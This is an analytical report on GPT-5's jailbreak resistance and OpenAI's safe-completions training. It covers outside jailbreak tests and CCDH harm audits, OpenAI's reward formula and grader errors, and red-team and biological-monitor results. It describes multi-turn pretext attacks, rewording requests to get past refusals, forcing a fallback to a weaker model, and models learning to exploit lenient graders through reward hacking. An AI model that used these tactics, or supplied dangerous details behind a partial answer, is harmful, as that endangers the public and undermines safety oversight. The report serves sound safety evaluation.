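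Abdullahi (2025), in *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*, reported that GPT-5 had resisted all attempts to jailbreak it, but this is true only of the 20 attempts with this prompt. NeuralTrust and Tenable had jailbroken the model with other methods two months earlier. An attacker who adapts each message to a model's last reply can still jailbreak a model that resists a fixed prompt.

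The result for GPT-5-mini matters because users can be switched to it without choosing it. NBC News reported that the switch happened after 10 messages in five hours for free users and 160 in three hours for Plus subscribers. Tenable's conversation would have fitted within the free limit. A longer attack might exceed it, and its last and most sensitive questions could then go to a model that is easier to jailbreak. An attacker could also use up the limit on purpose with trivial questions. NBC News didn't report testing a conversation that crossed the limit, so this route is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated.

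The figure also may not apply to the mini model that free users reached after running out of messages. The API name "gpt-5-mini" refers to the small reasoning model, but those users might have reached the mini version of the fast model instead. NBC News treated the tested model and the fallback as the same model.

Comparing GPT-5-mini with its predecessor, o4-mini, is the most useful way to test the suspicion about partial answers. OpenAI trained every GPT-5 model with safe-completions, while o4-mini came out before the method did. The attack succeeded about half as often on GPT-5-mini. OpenAI changed much else between the two models, so the new training may not explain the improvement, but the result would be surprising if safe-completions generally made models easier to jailbreak. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini both had the new training, and only GPT-5-mini failed, so a model's size, or how much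 it reasons, may matter more than whether it gives partial answers.

NBC News asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, to review 10 of oss-120b's replies about biological weapons. Many individual steps seemed correct, but they appeared to come from different sources and probably wouldn't have worked together. The launch-week testers hadn't reported asking a specialist to judge the answers they got.

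### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's comparison

For its October 2025 report, *The Illusion of AI Safety*, CCDH sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to each of two models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Kaun (2026), presenting the group's work, reports that 53% of GPT-5's responses and 43% of GPT-4o's were harmful. Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* gives the counts as 63 and 52.

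A difference of 11 responses is suggestive but not conclusive. If both models were equally likely to give a harmful answer, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. Landymore nevertheless concluded that GPT-5 was "demonstrably a step backwards".

CCDH's other main finding was that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its responses, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, a difference too large to be chance. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that GPT-5 also answered some prompts that GPT-4o had refused, often placing a warning beside the risky content. For instance, GPT-5 wrote a fictional suicide note that GPT-4o had refused to write.

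Critics of partial answers worry about this behavior. GPT-5's offer to explain the Molotov cocktail's history gave Tenable's tester an easy next question, and an offer of further help in nearly every reply would do the same for other attackers. CCDH blamed the new training. According to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025), the group's report claimed that safe-completions prevented unsafe output less well than refusals had.

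The figures don't establish that safe-completions caused GPT-5's offers of further help. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in far more than safety training, and a chatbot may end its replies with such offers simply because its developer likes that style. If GPT-5 made them just as often in reply to harmless questions, safe-completions would be an unlikely cause. The 99% measures how often GPT-5 invited another message, and an invitation does no harm if the next answer is safe. CCDH interpreted the invitations as putting engagement ahead of users' safety, which would be a product decision rather than a flaw in the training method.

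The two organizations may also have disagreed about what counts as harmful. Under safe-completions, a model can discuss a sensitive subject as long as it leaves out dangerous details. A reviewer might reasonably decide that someone at risk of suicide shouldn't get a fictional suicide note, however carefully written. By that standard, some of GPT-5's failures would be answers that OpenAI had intended.

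OpenAI objected that CCDH had tested GPT-5 through the API, without ChatGPT's extra protections, and before an update in early October. Landymore quotes the company as saying that the updated model was better at detecting distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the second objection some support. It dates the update to 3 October and says the update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. But an improvement that large also implies that the August model needed much improvement, which somewhat supports CCDH's complaint about the version it tested.

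### Tests of ChatGPT itself

The first objection is a good reason to test the chatbot as people actually use it, which CCDH did in 2026 with accounts set up as belonging to children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of the responses were harmful, rising to 82% when the testers used simple workarounds for the safeguards. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) attributes the higher figure to disguising the risky prompts. Neither percentage is comparable with GPT-5's 53%, because CCDH used a different type of account and tested more than a year later. Within the 2026 test, though, disguising the request doubled the failure rate, a much bigger effect than the ten-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

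The US Government Accountability Office also tested four chatbots that year. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), all four initially refused but later supplied information for hypothetical attacks. As Tenable's exchange with GPT-5 had already suggested, a chatbot that refuses at first may still comply later in the conversation.

In another audit, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) ran multi-turn attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, both as consumer products and through their APIs, to measure how much safety the consumer product adds. It also tested Meta AI as a consumer product. The audit counted an attack as successful only if the system produced the harmful content in full, and 145 of 420 attacks (about 35%) succeeded. The total combines systems that nearly always refused with weaker ones, so it isn't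 an estimate of ChatGPT's failure rate.

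## OpenAI's experiment comparing safe-completions with refusal training

The outside testers couldn't isolate the effect of safe-completions, because the older models they compared with GPT-5 differed from it in many ways. OpenAI could, because it had trained two smaller models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. Its safe-completions paper compares those two models, and also compares o3 with gpt-5-thinking. In both comparisons, the model with safe-completion training was more helpful and, on most measures, at least as safe. But the paper reports no multi-turn attacks on any of the four models.

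### One request in two wordings

The paper begins with a mistake by o3. OpenAI asked it for technical specifications for setting off firework material from a distance, wording the request like an engineering problem. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, o3 treated this as a technical calculation, and it gave a full answer with figures and recommended equipment. When OpenAI asked for the same information more bluntly, o3 classified the request as seeking help with an explosive or incendiary device, which OpenAI's policy forbids, and refused in one sentence.

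Neither wording mentioned a purpose, and someone preparing a fireworks display could have sent either. OpenAI blames refusal training for making o3 rely on apparent intent. Once o3 had classified a request as innocent, the training did little to make it withhold dangerous details. An attacker who found an innocent-sounding wording could therefore get all of those details at once.

Unlike o3, GPT-5 declined to give the figures in response to the engineering version. It explained why and pointed the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment. It also offered to draft a checklist for suppliers and a generic template without numbers. OpenAI presents this as high-level guidance in place of full compliance, although it's close to a polite refusal, and GPT-5 called it one in its chain of thought. The paper prints GPT-5's answer to the engineering version only, so the example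 doesn't show whether GPT-5 would treat the two wordings alike.

Wording still affected the safety of a later OpenAI model's answers. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, on five phrasings of each of 115 dual-use requests. On average, a model answered all five phrasings safely 53% of the time and all five unsafely 21% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, safety depended on the phrasing. These averages cover models from several developers, so they don't measure safe-completions specifically. The researchers also scored each answer's usefulness from 0 to 1, giving unsafe answers a zero. GPT-5.4's scores typically varied by 0.27 between phrasings of the same request, but by only 0.08 when unsafe answers were excluded. The researchers infer that small changes in wording can make GPT-5.4 answer unsafely, which is a milder version of o3's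 fault.

### Three kinds of answer

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI had used for o1 and o3. Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers (OpenAI, *Deliberative alignment*, 2024). Both methods have two stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns by imitating examples. To make an example, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a safety-related request together with the relevant policy, and records its reasoning and answer. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the request and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so the new model has to learn what the policy contains.

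For o3, the instruction was to decide whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training gives the model three options:

- **Direct answer:** The request is harmless, so the model answers it fully.
- **Safe-completion:** The policy restricts the content without forbidding it outright, so the model gives high-level guidance and leaves out operational detail.
- **Refusal with redirection:** The model can't safely meet even part of the request, so it politely declines, gives a short reason and suggests alternatives.

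The paper's sample training conversation uses the last option. A user asks about walking out of a shop with earbuds they haven't paid for, and the assistant declines, explains the legal risk and suggests saving up.

OpenAI had already mentioned the middle option in 2024, when it said that deliberative alignment let it draw the boundary between "compliance, refusal, and safe completion" in finer detail. So o3 may already have had some training in partial answers, and the two methods may differ less than their names suggest.

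The new method may also have inherited weaknesses from the old one. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that models trained with deliberative alignment can keep unsafe behavior from the base model, the version that existed before safety training, even after they learn to reason like a stronger and safer model. They did not test GPT-5.

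### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI's system scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Under refusal training, the safety score depended on whether the model had correctly refused. Safe-completion training uses two reward models, which are models that do the scoring. Each looks at the prompt and the final answer. One gives a score *s* for safety and the other a score *h* for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

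*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer that fully complies with the policy gets *s* = 1, and one that severely or definitely violates it gets *s* = 0. Borderline violations of low severity get scores in between.

Because OpenAI multiplied the safety and helpfulness scores, a complete set of dangerous instructions scores zero, whereas an average would have given it 0.5 for its helpfulness. A bare refusal also scores low, because it is perfectly safe but nearly useless. A model that refused every sensitive request would have done well on the safety half of its training under the old method if the requests really were dangerous, but under the new one it also has to offer something useful.

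OpenAI counts two kinds of helpfulness. Direct helpfulness is how well the answer does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's wellbeing and underlying goals, for instance with safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The helpfulness model gives one score for both, and an answer can score highly for either. When a full answer would violate the policy, the model being trained can still earn a good reward through indirect helpfulness.

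This might explain why GPT-5 offered some history after refusing Tenable's opening request. An alternative close to what the user wanted would presumably seem more helpful than an unrelated one, but it would also leave an attacker closer to the goal. OpenAI didn't study what happens in a conversation after such an offer.

A developer can reward a model for offering alternatives without also rewarding partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but makes its refusals more explanatory and constructive. A model trained this way would give an attacker less material to build on than one that gives partial answers, but it would also turn away more people with legitimate dual-use questions.

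### From "advice or instructions" to "meaningful facilitation"

OpenAI also changed the policy that the safety score depends on. Under its previous policy on illicit behavior, a model had to refuse if the prompt sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or looked too much like it did. The new test is "meaningful facilitation", which OpenAI defines as materially lowering the barrier to harmful action. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and help with ideas can all count.

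The model still may not give highly actionable or targeted help, but it may now give general information about subjects it would once have refused to discuss. In OpenAI's example, the model may answer a question about car thieves' most effective tactics with a broad overview of well-known methods.

By this standard, GPT-5 was allowed to tell Tenable's tester about the history of the Molotov cocktail, but not to give a complete procedure, even one attributed to soldiers in 1939. The early answers in that conversation were probably what OpenAI intended, but the last one broke OpenAI's own rules. The redacted answer in NeuralTrust's test also broke them if it was as detailed as the firm described.

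A user's intent still matters in one case, when they clearly state a harmful aim, such as wanting to blow up a building. The model should then refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. Tenable's tester had asked outright how to make the weapon but hadn't mentioned a plan to use it, so it's unclear whether this rule applied. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it trained that model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

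The policy change also affects how to interpret OpenAI's results. OpenAI's automated safety grader checked answers against the company's policies, presumably the new ones. A refusal would count as safe under either version, but an overview of car theft would count as safe only under the new one. If such overviews are more dangerous than OpenAI believes, its tests would overstate the safety of models that give them.

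There is some evidence that high-level answers can be harmful. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the models' answers to dual-use requests by type and had an automated grader judge whether each was harmful. It marked 58% of the high-level answers on the requested topic as unsafe, compared with 52% of answers that simply did what the user asked and 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that.

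Models may save high-level answers for the riskiest requests and answer milder ones directly, which would raise the unsafe share of the high-level group, so the result doesn't show that vagueness makes an answer more dangerous. The grader also wasn't applying OpenAI's policy, so it may have marked some answers as unsafe that OpenAI would allow. Still, the researchers offer a reasonable explanation, which is that an overview can reveal how something works or where its weak points are even if it leaves out the steps.

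### When a little more detail pays

Suppose a user asks a question whose full answer would be a dangerous recipe. The scores below are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI.

| Answer | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*h* × *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| More detailed, borderline answer | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
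| The same borderline answer, graded too leniently | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

With accurate scores, the overview earns the highest reward, so training pushes the model towards it. But the borderline answer earns more if the safety model scores it above 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. Its accurate score is 0.7, so an error of just over 0.05 is enough to make training favor the wrong answer. For the full recipe to beat the overview, the safety model would have to score it more than 0.6 too high. The reward is therefore most sensitive to scoring errors close to the boundary, where an attacker who asks for slightly more each time spends most of the conversation.

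Even a perfect grader wouldn't fully solve this, because OpenAI's formula is looser than its stated aim of maximizing helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". A strict rule would give no reward to any answer with a safety score (*s*) below 1. Under OpenAI's formula, if the borderline answer were completely helpful (*h* = 1.0) and its safety score were correctly 0.7, it would earn 0.70 and beat the overview. A model can therefore earn more reward by committing a mild violation if doing so makes the answer sufficiently more helpful. However, the formula also gives the model a stronger signal to avoid severe violations than mild ones, which a strict rule wouldn't do.

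Occasional random errors by the grader should largely cancel out over many thousands of answers, but consistent errors don't, because reinforcement learning trains the model to produce more of whatever the grader overrates. If OpenAI's safety model had tended to score dangerous details too leniently when they were presented as history or fiction, GPT-5 would have learned to supply them in that form. No one has shown that this happened, and OpenAI doesn't report how accurate its reward model was on borderline answers.

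Uppaal and colleagues compared the harm ratings of an automated grader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with those of four people. The grader underrated the harm of answers to dual-use requests by an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with only 0.08 for benign and malicious requests. OpenAI used a different grader, so its error may differ, but an error of about a quarter of the scale would be far larger than the example above requires.

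Graders can also find it hard to classify answers. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), an automated pipeline and a human rater sorted 105 answers by type and agreed on 72 (68.6%). Some disagreements were about "safe help", the category closest to a safe-completion. With only one human rater, it's hard to know which classifications were right.

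*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, reports that models in training exploit a reward model's blind spots most on ambiguous cases. It warns that adding more of these cases without improving the reward makes the problem worse. One remedy is to train the reward model for ambiguous cases. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model that was trained on borderline and severe violations and gives a graded score. Models trained with it refused fewer harmless requests while remaining safe.

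Refusal training also depends on a grader, and the grader's mistakes can be more serious. If it wrongly marks a dangerous request as one the model should have complied with, it rewards a full answer. Safe-completion training makes that kind of error less likely, but requires the grader to make many more borderline judgments about how much detail is too much.

### The matched pair and the production pair

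OpenAI trained the matched pair with a setup similar to that of o4-mini. Both models had the same architecture, initial training data, and amount of safety training, and their later training differed only in that one used refusal training and the other used safe-completions. The second comparison used two models that OpenAI had released, o3 and gpt-5-thinking. That comparison is more realistic, but the cause of any difference is harder to identify because gpt-5-thinking was also newer, more capable, and trained on different data.

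OpenAI tested all four models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from anonymized ChatGPT traffic. About two thirds concerned illicit behavior, and the rest involved hate, sexual content or sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model then labeled each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, marked each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

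In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. It was slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and much more helpful on malicious ones, where its average rating was more than a point higher.

The ratings behind that last gain cover only answers that the grader had already marked safe. A bare refusal gets 1 out of 4, a refusal with safety advice gets 2, and a useful alternative can get 3. The safe-completion model gained more than a point largely by explaining its refusals and suggesting alternatives, so much of the improvement reflects OpenAI's decision to count those as helpful.

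In the production pair, gpt-5-thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was also more helpful. Much of the gain on malicious prompts probably comes from some difference between the models other than safe-completions, because the matched pair showed no comparable improvement on those prompts. OpenAI suggests that stronger models learn safe-completions better, which could also be true, but testing this would require a refusal-trained version of GPT-5.

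In a footnote, OpenAI reports one "small regression" for the safe-completion model in the matched pair, on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. This category would include a blunt request for weapon instructions. On dual-use prompts about illicit behavior, the same model showed one of its larger safety gains. The new training seems to have helped most with disguised requests, where o3 had failed, while making the model slightly worse on openly harmful ones. However, OpenAI's grader tended to label doubtful prompts as malicious, so some of the requests behind the regression may have been ambiguous too.

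### How harmful the unsafe answers were

OpenAI says the extra failures in the footnote were probably minor, because its safe-completion models generally made less serious mistakes. To measure seriousness, OpenAI had a reasoning model rate the harm in each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the consequences could be and how likely they were. The reasoning model didn't see OpenAI's content policy. In both pairs, the safe-completion model had a smaller share of its unsafe answers rated moderate or high.

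OpenAI's clearest figures come from a separate set of 620 prompts related to dangerous biology. Of gpt-5-thinking's unsafe answers, 11.0% were of moderate harm and 3.7% of high harm, for a total of 14.7%. The total for o3 was 42.7%.

These are shares of the unsafe answers, not of all answers, so a lower serious share doesn't necessarily mean less serious harm. Suppose a refusal-trained model gives 100 unsafe answers, 40 of them serious, and a second model gives 200, of which 40 are serious and 160 mild. The second model's serious share is 20%, half that of the first, although it does as much serious harm and more harm overall.

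This didn't happen with gpt-5-thinking on the biology prompts. It gave unsafe answers less often than o3, and a smaller share of them were serious, so serious answers must have become rarer overall, by at least 65% based on the two percentages alone. The problem is more relevant to the matched pair on malicious illicit prompts, where the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers. An appendix to the paper charts severity as a share of all answers to the main prompts, and it still shows a shift towards milder harm. But the chart groups answers by the user's intent and doesn't separate out illicit behavior, so it can't confirm OpenAI's explanation of the footnote.

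On the biology prompts, the safe-completion model in the matched pair was only as safe as the refusal-trained model, but its helpfulness score was about half a point higher. Making the model more helpful without making it less safe is a real achievement in a field where researchers often ask dual-use questions. The lack of a safety gain also suggests that something other than safe-completion training accounted for a large part of gpt-5-thinking's much better safety score on these prompts.

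The severity results also leave out every answer the first grader marked safe. An overview that passed counts as harmless even if it contained something an attacker could use, so the results can't show whether several acceptable answers might add up to a dangerous one.

### Ratings by people

OpenAI also had people rate answers to 2,000 illicit-behavior prompts from the same pool. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without knowing which model had produced which. They rated the safety of each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and OpenAI counted a 2 or 3 as safe. They also chose the more helpful answer, with ties allowed.

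| Measure | Matched pair: refusal training | Matched pair: safe-completions | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety rating (0–3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Chosen as more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the matched pair, the safe-completion model received ratings of 0 a third less often than the refusal-trained model, and gpt-5-thinking received them half as often as o3. When OpenAI asked which answer better balanced helping with avoiding harm, the reviewers again favored the safe-completion models.

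The reviewers used their own judgment instead of OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are the best evidence against the suspicion that partial answers seem safe only because OpenAI rewrote its rules. Most reviewers evidently did not object to the partial answers they saw. Within the matched pair, however, the safety gain was only three percentage points, compared with a 23-point lead in helpfulness. OpenAI recruited reviewers with a good record on office-type tasks. They may not have known which details of a weapon or a pathogen matter, so their ratings are more convincing for questions about shoplifting than for questions about biology.

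### What OpenAI did not test

Neither comparison included gpt-5-main, NeuralTrust's likely target. All four models in the paper reason before they answer. This may matter a lot, because OpenAI attributes the gain on dual-use prompts to the model's explicit reasoning about how to construct a safe answer, which the first stage of training teaches. OpenAI doesn't explain in the paper how it adapted the method for a model that answers without long reasoning, or whether the benefits were as large.

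The researchers knew about the kind of attack Tenable would use. They describe jailbreaks that hide a harmful aim behind a pretext such as coursework, then nudge the model from general discussion towards specifics. In defining dual-use prompts, they give the example of a request for a historical description of a bomb recipe. They expected safe-completions to help against such attacks by discouraging detail in proportion to the risk, but they report no experiment in which an attacker tried this kind of jailbreak.

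The ChatGPT prompts are a poor substitute for a multi-turn jailbreak, in which the attacker chooses each message in response to what the model has just written. Some of the prompts may have come from longer conversations, since graders were told to assess only the last answer in a conversation. But the user's messages were already fixed, and any earlier replies would have come from whichever model the user was talking to at the time.

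OpenAI already had the two matched models that a proper test would need, and Microsoft's researchers had already automated Crescendo. Running the same kind of attack on both models, with the same number of attempts on each, would have shown whether the model trained to give partial answers was easier to lead, step by step, to a dangerous answer.

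## OpenAI's own safety tests before and after launch

OpenAI tested GPT-5 in long conversations but didn't report such tests for the matched models. It published the results in the system card, along with its StrongReject scores and the findings of outside testers. The results are generally better for gpt-5-thinking than for gpt-5-main, the chat model that NeuralTrust probably attacked. OpenAI published two retests of the chat model in autumn 2025. By July 2026 it was running tests in which an attacker adapts to the model's replies, the kind that would have been most useful at launch.

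### StrongReject and known jailbreaks

In its version of StrongReject, OpenAI inserts a known jailbreak into requests for disallowed content from its ordinary safety tests. An automated grader then checks the model's answers against OpenAI's content policies. The score, not_unsafe, is the share of answers that violate none of those policies. Refusals and harmless partial answers both count as safe, so the test doesn't penalize GPT-5 for refusing less often.

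| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
| Violence | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Sexual content | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.961 |

OpenAI described gpt-5-main as "close to parity" with GPT-4o, which is fair. It scored lower in three categories and higher in one, and the gap was never more than 0.7 percentage points. OpenAI didn't give the number of prompts, so even the direction of these differences may be due to chance.

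In OpenAI's tests, gpt-5-thinking failed on violence prompts about once in 1,000 attempts, and gpt-5-main about once in 19. A request for Molotov cocktail instructions would probably count as a violence prompt.

These scores are hard to reconcile with SPLX's scan, in which GPT-4o scored much higher for safety than GPT-5. If the new training had made GPT-5 that much easier to jailbreak, OpenAI's test should have shown some sign of it. But OpenAI and SPLX used different attacks, and SPLX may have marked partial answers more harshly.

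High scores against known jailbreaks are weak evidence that a model would resist a conversation like NeuralTrust's. A developer has had time to study known jailbreaks and train its models to resist them, and a fixed prompt can't adapt to the model's replies as NeuralTrust's tester could.

An average score can also be misleading, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works. Suppose a test used 20 jailbreaks equally often, and a model always resisted 19 of them and never resisted the other. It would score 0.95, about the same as gpt-5-main on violence, but anyone who knew that one jailbreak could get an answer every time.

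Another result in the system card shows how much the choice of attack matters. OpenAI tested the reasoning models on difficult prompts from experienced testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, who had been trying to get dangerous biological information. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini answered safely slightly more often than gpt-5-thinking (93.6% versus 92.1%). Yet the jailbreak NBC News tried two months later worked far better on GPT-5-mini than on GPT-5, a difference nobody could have predicted from these figures.

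### Conversations modeled on ChatGPT use

A second set of tests, the Production Benchmarks, resembled a multi-turn attack more closely. OpenAI had introduced them because its recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test of disallowed requests. The test conversations resemble real ChatGPT use, cover several languages and are "highly multiturn", meaning the user and the model have already exchanged several messages. OpenAI deliberately made them difficult, so models fail on them much more often than in ordinary use.

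On these conversations, gpt-5-main handled violent and nonviolent illicit requests significantly better than GPT-4o. OpenAI credited safe-completions, which it said helped the model deal with ambiguous intent. But gpt-5-main did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers judged the sexually exploitative violations to be of low severity. The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, generally matched or beat o3.

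The strongest evidence in the system card against the suspicion about partial answers is that gpt-5-main, the fast model, did better than GPT-4o on illicit requests. This result comes from conversations of several turns and covers the type of content that NeuralTrust and Tenable extracted. If partial answers generally helped users extract such content, gpt-5-main should have done worse.

OpenAI's explanation for the improvement is less certain. It fits the matched-pair experiment, where safe-completions helped most with dual-use requests. But gpt-5-main differed from GPT-4o in other ways besides its safety training, and OpenAI didn't test a version of gpt-5-main trained to refuse.

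The conversations are also scripted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes them as typically very long and "seeded with undesired behavior from past models in the previous turns". The model under test takes over a conversation in which an older model has already misbehaved, and has to write a safe reply.

This resembles the last step of the storytelling attack, when gpt-5-chat had to continue a story that had been moving towards the weapon. Another model wrote the earlier replies, but that may not matter much, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Llama 3 responded similarly to a conversation regardless of who appeared to have written it. However, a scripted user can't exploit the new model's replies. The benchmark therefore tests whether gpt-5-main can recover after a conversation has turned harmful, and reveals little about how easily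 an attacker could steer it there.

### Attacks by human experts

OpenAI also paid for tests in which people could adapt their approach. For one, it assembled 25 testers with backgrounds in defense, intelligence, law enforcement and security, and asked them to seek help planning violent attacks. They asked about topics including the security of sensitive sites and how to make and use deadly weapons. Many posed as authority figures or claimed a legitimate safety need, a tactic similar to Tenable's pose as a history student.

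The testers saw replies from gpt-5-thinking and o3 side by side, without knowing which model wrote which, and rated them throughout each conversation. They judged gpt-5-thinking safer 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval: 63.7% to 66.5%). OpenAI attributed the result to the level of detail in the models' answers and to safe-completions. These testers were better placed to judge dangerous details than the reviewers in the safe-completions paper.

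OpenAI reported an effect size (Cohen's *h*) of 0.61 and called it "large", though by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. That figure compares 65.1% with the 34.9% of judgments that favored o3. Measured against the 50% expected from two equally safe models, *h* is only about 0.31.

The ratings are also comparative. A tester who thought both answers were dangerous still had to say which was safer, and OpenAI didn't report how often either model gave real help with an attack. The comparison didn't include gpt-5-main. It suggests that gpt-5-thinking was safer than o3 when skilled people tried to manipulate the models, but it can't show whether safe-completions or another change was responsible.

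A similar comparison for biological weapons had a closer result. The testers, who had or were studying for PhDs, judged gpt-5-thinking safer 60.0% of the time, with an interval of 53.2% to 66.9%.

Microsoft's AI Red Team came closest to anticipating the launch jailbreaks. More than 70 of the company's security and safety experts attacked versions of gpt-5-thinking by hand over several weeks. They also used PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for automating such attacks, to run almost a million hostile conversations. According to the summary OpenAI published, the model was highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks. But tailored multi-turn attacks "may occasionally succeed" with a high degree of effort, and the resulting output was generally limited to moderate harm, comparable to existing models.

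OpenAI therefore acknowledged the weakness in its launch documents a day before NeuralTrust published its demonstration. A Molotov cocktail recipe arguably fits Microsoft's description of moderate harm. Tenable's four questions are harder to reconcile with "a high degree of effort", but Tenable may not have been testing gpt-5-thinking, and NeuralTrust almost certainly wasn't. Microsoft's finding is also vague, because "occasionally" could mean ten successes or ten thousand in almost a million conversations.

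CyberScoop quoted the system card as reporting 9,000 hours of outside testing, but OpenAI now puts the total at more than 5,000. OpenAI has edited the card since launch, so the figure may have changed, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

OpenAI describes the campaigns as an assessment of gpt-5-thinking, and they covered prompt injection and biological weapons as well as jailbreaks and attack planning. Concentrating on the most capable model makes sense if the main worry is catastrophic misuse, but it meant that human testers gave less attention to the model that answered most questions in ChatGPT.

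### Extra monitoring for biological weapons

OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, as a precaution. In addition to training the model not to help anyone make a biological weapon, OpenAI added two automated checks that run during conversations. A fast classifier first detects whether the content relates to biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines whether the answer falls into a dangerous category and whether the user may see it. The checks cover the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answer. OpenAI can also ban users who keep asking for dangerous biological information.

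These checks would not have covered a request for an incendiary device such as a Molotov cocktail. The first classifier detects biology-related content, and even if it flagged such a request by mistake, the second model would still check for biological threats. The system also runs only on gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, not on gpt-5-main. OpenAI describes no comparable real-time check for incendiary weapons and seems to have relied mainly on the model's training for those requests.

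In tests of the biological safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found several jailbreaks that overcame gpt-5-thinking's trained refusals without making its answers any worse. OpenAI's monitor, a second layer of protection, then flagged the content. But one jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI said it was fixing the problem. The institute had access to details of the safeguards that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have.

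In another campaign, 19 testers with PhDs in biology reported 46 potential jailbreaks after about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that only three had produced specific information of practical use for a biological weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, collected 277 successful jailbreaks from 28,367 attempts, a rate of about 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples, found that the monitor would have stopped 58, and said the other two weren't really successes.

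On a deliberately hard set of examples, the monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI accepted the false alarms so that the monitor would miss less. Treating every mention of a weapon this way would interrupt many legitimate conversations, such as those of history students, which may be one reason to reserve such monitoring for the worst cases.

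OpenAI also considered gradual extraction, but only for biology. It described a user who asks for slightly more detail each time or combines harmless answers from different sessions. OpenAI judged the risk low because novices in a test of its safeguards had been "unable to gain significant uplift". This result is somewhat reassuring about biological weapons, where a second model checks the answers, but it provides little evidence about subjects where the model's own training is the only protection.

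### The chat model after launch

OpenAI next published safety scores for the chat model on 27 October 2025, when it compared the 15 August version with a 3 October update in its addendum on sensitive conversations. The August version came out a week after NeuralTrust's demonstration and four days after Tenable's post, so it is probably similar but not identical to the model NeuralTrust attacked.

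The October update improved all four StrongReject scores. The score for violence rose from 0.942 to 0.968, and the score for nonviolent crime from 0.926 to 0.957. On the Production Benchmarks, the score for violent illicit requests rose from 0.782 to 0.834, so about one in six answers in those difficult conversations still broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI said the update was meant to help people in distress, so either that training had wider benefits or OpenAI changed more than it announced.

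Two weeks later, the GPT-5.1 addendum gave a single StrongReject score for each model. OpenAI also reported Production Benchmark results for the same models.

| Model | StrongReject | Violent illicit requests | Nonviolent illicit requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat model, 15 August | 0.683 | 0.783 | 0.700 |
| GPT-5 chat model, 3 October | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.807 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.853 |
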